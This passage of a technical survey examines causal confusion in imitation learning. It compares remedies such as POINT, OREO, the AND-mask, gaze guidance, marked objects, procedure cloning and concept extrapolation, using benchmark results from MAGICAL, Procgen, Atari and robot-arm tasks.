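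They recorded their own demonstrations for variants of MAGICAL's MatchRegions task, 50 for the one-block variant and 100 for each of the others. Each recording began from a new random arrangement, because they considered the benchmark's single arrangement too strict. For Procgen, they took 64 recordings of a PPO agent on the usual 200 levels and removed the backgrounds. The table compares POINT with plain cloning and with two simple remedies, dropout (switching off random units during training) and random image cropping. MAGICAL scores are the share of target blocks delivered. Procgen scores run from 0 for a random agent to 1 for the demonstrator.

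| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout | Crop | POINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| One block and a distractor | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Two blocks | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Two blocks and a distractor | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Three blocks | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CoinRun | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Jumper | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
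| Miner | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| FruitBot | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| BigFish | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The rise from 0.09 to 0.63 is the largest in MAGICAL, but cropping alone produced more than half of that gain. Across the five MAGICAL tasks, POINT beat the better of dropout and cropping by an average of 22 percentage points. In CoinRun, it beat dropout by 6 points, with three training runs per method. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gains in Procgen were smaller because players there react mostly to what is nearby and seldom have to relate distant objects. CoinRun's coin stayed at the right-hand end throughout, so it is unclear from the 0.87 whether these clones look for it.

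POINT also helped on a real robot arm trained on 75 demonstrations of moving an object. With no distracting objects on the table, the arm succeeded in 55% of 20 trials with POINT, compared with 35% with a clone trained with dropout. With three distracting objects, the figures were 45% and 10%.

The method is appropriate only if the task does not depend on absolute position. Suppose a gripper has to stop above an unmarked spot on a bare table whose edges are out of view. The demonstrator moves right when the gripper is to the left of the spot and left when it is to the right, and each case occurs half of the time. There is no other object in view, so the clone cannot use the gripper's position relative to something else. Features that predict the action must therefore carry at least one bit about the gripper's absolute position. If the heatmap falls on the gripper and training removes all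 positional information, the clone can only guess, and its loss rises from 0 to ln 2, or 0.69, per step.

Even a task that depends only on relations needs some positional information. If a robot and a block are placed independently at random along a line, the ideal feature is the displacement from one to the other. This displacement still carries 0.72 bits about the robot's position, because a robot at the left edge can only have the block on its right. In a square workspace, the total for both axes is 1.44 bits. Yin and colleagues estimated that the features carried 2.75 to 3.21 bits about each object's position with dropout and 1.09 to 1.26 bits with POINT. The successful clones had therefore lost much of the positional information but kept an amount that a purely relational policy might well need.

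### Dropping whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) reports a spurious cue that nobody had planted, the score displayed on the screen in the Atari game Pong, which a good player can ignore. Clones trained on ordinary images earned 3.1 points on average, on a scale from −21 to 21, and −15.6 when the researchers hid the displayed score. Clones trained with the score hidden earned 16.6 without it and 15.9 with it. The best evidence that the score acted as a shortcut is the improvement on ordinary images, from 3.1 to 15.9, because the drop to −15.6 could also come from the picture being unfamiliar.

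OREO, a method by Park and colleagues, hides random objects during training so that the clone cannot depend on any single one. Unlike hiding a cue by hand, this does not require knowing what the cue is. They first train a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a codebook of 512. Patches that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes. While the clone trains, the algorithm drops each code with probability ½, which removes every patch with that code, and scales up the remaining features to compensate. The method works best when the cue is a visible object whose codes differ from those of the objects the player needs.

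The main test of OREO used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, a setting that de Haan and colleagues introduced. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score, OREO raised the mean from 73.2% to 105.6% and the median from 44.1% to 51.2%. Dropping random patches without trying to find objects raised them to 91.7% and 49.8%. OREO had the best score in 15 of the games, but in Asterix it scored 181, against 292 for plain cloning. It also did worse than plain cloning in the CoinRun test by Yin and colleagues, scoring 0.69 against 0.75. One possible reason is that the clone needs to see saws and enemies to time its jumps, and OREO hides them in about half of the training images.

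The earlier example of the cup and the bowl shows what random dropping can achieve. There the arm mostly followed the bowl when the bowl's position entered on a larger scale. Now suppose that training drops each object independently with probability ½ and doubles whatever remains. If c and b are the shares of the reach that depend on the cup and the bowl, the expected squared error is proportional to

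(c + b − 1)² + c² + b²

This is smallest when c and b are both ⅓, whatever the scale of the inputs. The bowl loses its advantage, but the arm still relies on it as much as on the cup. The shares also add up to only ⅔, so the arm doesn't reach far enough. A deep network could correct the reach by adjusting to whichever objects are visible, but random dropping still does nothing to favor the cup over the bowl.

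### Keeping only what the levels agree on

Training normally averages the gradients from all levels, so a change to a weight can go ahead because it helps a great deal in a few of them. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* proposes a stricter rule, the AND-mask. For each weight, the algorithm checks in every level whether raising the weight would raise or lower the loss. It updates the weight only if

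|Σ sign(gₑ)| ≥ τd

where gₑ is the gradient in level e, d is the number of levels and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With 64 levels and a threshold of 0.4, at least 45 levels have to agree. If the signs were random, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. A background that predicts jumping in three levels therefore has little influence, while a saw that calls for a jump in most levels keeps its effect.

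The rule worked as intended in an artificial classification task. Each example contained a complicated spiral pattern that was the same in every environment and a simple shortcut that differed between environments. With 32 environments, the AND-mask was the only method tested that learned the spirals and reached perfect accuracy on new data. Ordinary training first did so with 1,024 environments.

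For the CoinRun test, the researchers cloned a PPO agent that had trained for 400 million steps on the full range of levels. They trained the clone on 1,000 frames from each of 64 levels, using the agent's probabilities for all actions, not only the action it took. They tested the clone on 2,000 frames, each from a different new level. They used a modified rule that processed one level at a time and kept a running average of the signs. In the five best runs, that average gave most weight to roughly the last three to seven levels.

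The researchers ran 1,024 trials of different settings with the mask and 1,024 without it. Clones from the ten best masked runs predicted the agent's probabilities on the new levels more accurately than clones from the ten best unmasked runs, which suggests that the mask reduced reliance on details of particular levels. But the researchers chose the best runs by their test loss, which makes both groups look more accurate than they are, and did not have the clones play the game.

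### General-purpose features

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without action labels, for instance to reconstruct an image or to match two altered copies of the same image. In experiments by Chen, Toyer and colleagues, this pretraining helped MAGICAL clones with new colours but not with new layouts. The results gave little support for the idea that encoders that represent objects better are generally less prone to shortcuts. Yin and colleagues designed POINT partly in response to that finding.

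Dai and colleagues got a similar result in a simulated task where a robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a sliding door if it was off. An encoder pretrained with self-supervision did significantly worse than their own method, whereas plain cloning did well. They suggest that the encoder's general features did not emphasise the state of the light. Pretraining can make a feature easier to use, but it cannot determine which of several predictive features the demonstrator was responding to.

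### Trying out candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues address causal confusion by finding the right features through experiment. They train one policy with random parts of its features masked and tell it which parts are masked. The resulting network contains a policy for each candidate set of causes. The learner then tries different masks, either by acting and recording the reward or by asking an expert for the right actions, and keeps the mask that works best. Unlike plain cloning, this method uses information that was not in the recordings. When Park and colleagues ran it without these trials, its mean score on the Atari games was 71.7%, slightly below plain cloning.

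The original version tried to divide an image into independent factors, which is difficult for complex scenes. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that independent factors are unnecessary and apply masks directly to the features of a standard image network. Their simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes stood in fixed places in every training scene, and the researchers removed them for the test.

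| Training and choice of mask | Success without the six cubes |
|---|---|
| Plain policy | 0.23 |
| Random masks in training, random mask in the test | 0.48 |
| Random masks in training, mask chosen by reward | 0.82 |
| Plain policy, six extra cubes with varied colours and places | 0.34 |
| Plain policy, one to six extra cubes, all numbers equally common | 0.91 |

The plain policy succeeded in 89% of attempts when the six cubes were present, so it depended on them. Random masking accounts for 0.25 of the 0.59 improvement, and the search for a good mask accounts for the rest. The mask has 153,600 entries, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. It fits a linear model of how each entry affects the reward and then favours masks with high predicted rewards.

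More varied training scenes worked even better, provided that many of them contained few extra cubes. They required new demonstrations, while the search required trial episodes with a reward. The strength of the search as evidence depends on the scenes used for those episodes. If the six cubes were always present, a mask that let the policy rely on them could earn the full reward. If they were absent, the search had access to the test conditions.

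Another approach is to have the expert correct the clone during training. In DAgger, the best-known method of this type, the clone plays, the expert gives the right action for each situation the clone reaches, and training resumes with these pairs added. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) describes DAgger as reducing the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in episode length. With an error rate ε of 1% and an episode of T = 100 steps, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1.

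DAgger deals well with the brake light. A clone that brakes only when the light is on will keep driving toward a pedestrian while the light is off. The demonstrator labels these frames "brake", so the data soon contain many frames in which the light is off but braking is correct. The clone's mistakes thus provide evidence against the shortcut that was missing from the original recordings. However, the demonstrator has to remain available and judge situations that the clone got into, which is harder than driving. In a car, somebody also has to prevent the clone's mistakes from causing an accident.

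### Where the demonstrator looks

People tend to look at what they are responding to, and an eye tracker can record this while they play. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use such recordings to guide the clone's encoder. They turn the demonstrator's gaze into a mask that is bright around the points the person looked at. It also includes fainter spots from earlier and later frames, because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what will soon matter. The training loss is

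L = L_clone + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖A(oᵢ) − gᵢ‖²

where A(oᵢ) is a map of how active the encoder is in each part of image i, gᵢ is the gaze mask, N is the number of images and M is the number of pixels in a mask. The clone needs no gaze data after training.

To justify the method, Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that irrelevant features don't affect where the demonstrator looks. Under this assumption, they prove that a policy is unaffected by such features if its internal representation can be recovered from the gaze alone. They acknowledge that a useful policy needs more information than the gaze provides, so the clones they train don't meet this condition. The assumption can also fail, because people may look at something irrelevant that distracts them.

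The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. With the previous action printed on the screen, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning, and OREO 11.3% higher. On unaltered screens, both scored 13.0% higher than plain cloning. The abstract's figure of 179% compares the size of such gains between methods, not the scores themselves.

Comparing scores with and without the cue gives a better idea of how much the gaze protected against it. With the previous action printed, plain clones kept an average of 70% of their usual score and GABRIL clones kept 78%. In Demon Attack, the GABRIL clone beat the plain one on both versions, but its score still fell from 1,123 to 437 when the action was printed. Much of GABRIL's benefit therefore seems to come from better features in general, and only part from resistance to the printed action.

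In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. In two Atari games, the cloned policies still did reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that the method is not designed for the copycat problem.

### Marking the relevant objects

A teacher can identify important objects more directly than through gaze. In Dai and colleagues' method, CIVIL, the teacher attaches small printed markers to important objects before the demonstration and names relevant objects during it. For the coffee task, the teacher might put a marker on the cup and say "pick up the cup".

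Training has two phases. In the first, a program blacks out everything in the camera image except the marked and named objects. An encoder learns features from these masked images, and part of its output has to reproduce the markers' positions. The policy learns to predict the demonstrated actions from the features. In the second phase, a new encoder c learns to produce the same features from the full image:

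L = Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

Here x is the state of the arm, y is the full image and y′ is the masked image. After this phase, the robot does not need markers or words.

The bowl can become a shortcut again in the second phase. If it stands beside the cup in every full image, the new encoder can infer the cup's position from the bowl and still match the target features perfectly. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues can add what they call play data, images of new arrangements with the relevant objects marked but no demonstrated actions. The bowl can stand anywhere in these images, so the encoder has to locate the cup directly. Someone still has to arrange scenes that separate the bowl from the cup, but doesn't have to demonstrate the task again.

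In the tests on a real robot arm, some cues held in every demonstration. One task was to press a red button that always had a yellow cup behind it during training, and another was to pick up a cup that always had a bowl in front of it. The researchers broke these pairings in the test and sometimes put the target in a new part of the table. CIVIL had a significantly higher success rate than two other methods in all four tasks, although each task had only 10 or 20 demonstrations.

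A study with ten participants tested whether adding markers and words to demonstrations is worth the extra effort. In five minutes, they recorded about 11 ordinary demonstrations or 9 with markers and words. The researchers then trained on seven minutes of each kind of data, which came to 15 ordinary demonstrations or 13 with the additions. The robot brought the cup to the coffee machine in over 77% of tests with CIVIL and in about 40% with plain cloning. Part of this advantage came from greater precision rather than from removing shortcuts, since plain cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The method also depends on the teacher identifying the right objects. If the teacher forgets one, the first phase hides something the robot needs, and if the teacher names an irrelevant one, the robot can still use it as a cue.

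### Copying the search as well as the action

Some demonstrators are computer programs that calculate each action, and their intermediate steps are available as training data. Yang and colleagues use these steps in a method called procedure cloning. Where an ordinary clone learns π(a|s), theirs learns the joint probability of the steps x₀, …, x_L and the action:

p(a, x | s) = p(a | x_L) · p(x₀ | s) · Πₗ p(xₗ | xₗ₋₁)

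In their maze experiments, the demonstrator used breadth-first search. The search starts at the agent's cell and explores outwards one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back to find the first move. The researchers saved a map of the explored cells after every step and trained a network to predict each map from the previous one. In a new maze, the network generates these maps one by one until it has traced a path back to the agent, then takes the move marked there.

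The clones trained on 5 to 40 mazes and then played 10 with new layouts. On 32×32 mazes, plain cloning solved nearly all of its training mazes but none of the new ones, while procedure cloning solved 100% of the new ones. The plain clone had evidently memorised its mazes, whereas the procedure clone had learned from the search steps a calculation that works for any arrangement of walls.

Another comparison shows that the extra data alone did not produce this result. Yang and colleagues trained a clone to predict the search maps as a side task while choosing its action directly from the image. This helped in mazes of 16×16 cells but not in larger ones. In procedure cloning, the network has to compute the action from the maps, so it cannot learn the search without using it to choose the action.

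The advantage was smaller in a task where two simulated robot arms swept particles into bowls. There the network first predicted the point the demonstrator's program was aiming for, and then the movement. It scored 83.9% on the task's success measure, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

Procedure cloning needs a demonstrator whose intermediate steps can be recorded, and the researcher has to decide how to represent them. It also takes more computation, since the network generates all the steps before each action. The PPO agents that usually serve as demonstrators in Procgen choose actions directly from the image, so there is no search to copy. A person could explain their reasoning, but the explanation would be less complete than a program's record of its steps.

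### Cues that every training level shares

When all the levels share a cue, whether a method can help depends on what can be learned about the task from the demonstrator's actions. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the cup's position still changes between recordings, and the arm's movements change with it. Removing the bowl from the images therefore forces the clone to use the cup. In CoinRun, the direction of travel never changes. A policy can go right without using the coin, the wall or any other object as a cue, so removing other objects from the images would not force it to use the coin.

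Adding information about the coin doesn't solve this. Gaze data or a marker can make the encoder represent the coin accurately, but the policy head can ignore those features and go right without increasing the training loss. The table's entries for the other methods are based on the same reasoning and assume that every recording contains the cue. No one has compared the methods this way in an experiment.

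| Method | Bowl always beside the cup | Coin always at the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| POINT | No, distance to the bowl is as relational as distance to the cup | No, going right requires no object's position |
| OREO | Partly, the arm relies on both objects | No, going right remains correct whichever object disappears |
| AND-mask | No, the bowl predicts the reach in every recording | No, all levels favour going right |
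| Gaze | Partly, since the bowl is close to where the person looks | No, the policy can ignore the coin |
| Marked objects | Yes, if extra images show the bowl elsewhere | No, the policy can ignore the coin |
| Search steps | Yes, if the steps refer to the cup | Possibly, if the search starts or ends at the coin |
| Trial episodes or expert queries | Yes, in scenes where the bowl has moved | Yes, in levels where the coin has moved |

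Training a network to reproduce recorded search steps is the most promising way to teach it about the coin from ordinary levels, because a search for the coin and a search for the right-hand wall could leave different records. But if the coin always touches the wall, the network can reproduce those steps almost exactly by learning to end its search at the wall, which would move the ambiguity from the action to the search.

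Trial episodes need altered levels because, in ordinary levels, a mask that hides the coin earns as much reward as one that shows it, and an expert who answers the clone's questions will always say to go right. Playing badly doesn't help the CoinRun clone, since it cannot move the coin. In the brake-light example, by contrast, the clone's own driving separates the light from the pedestrian.

Concept extrapolation uses altered levels that have no demonstrations or rewards. Its developers trained a CoinRun agent by reinforcement learning on ordinary levels, then let it explore levels with the coin in random places. The algorithm searches for goals that fit the original rewards equally well but differ in the new levels. In CoinRun, it found "go right" and "get the coin". The agent can then pursue both goals, or a person can look at an image of success under each and pick the correct one.

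The company developing the method reported that the agent pursuing both goals doubled the standard agent's small lead over random movement to the right, and that the agent given one human answer more than quadrupled it. If the original lead was the 3.6 percentage points that Armstrong and colleagues measured, the two agents collected the coin in about 63% and at least 70% of altered levels, respectively. This is a clear improvement, but even an agent with the right goal still failed to reach the coin in many levels.

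One answer is enough here because the algorithm has already narrowed the question to two possible goals. Behavioural cloning uses similar evidence much less effectively, because a network can memorise the few recordings that show the coin elsewhere.
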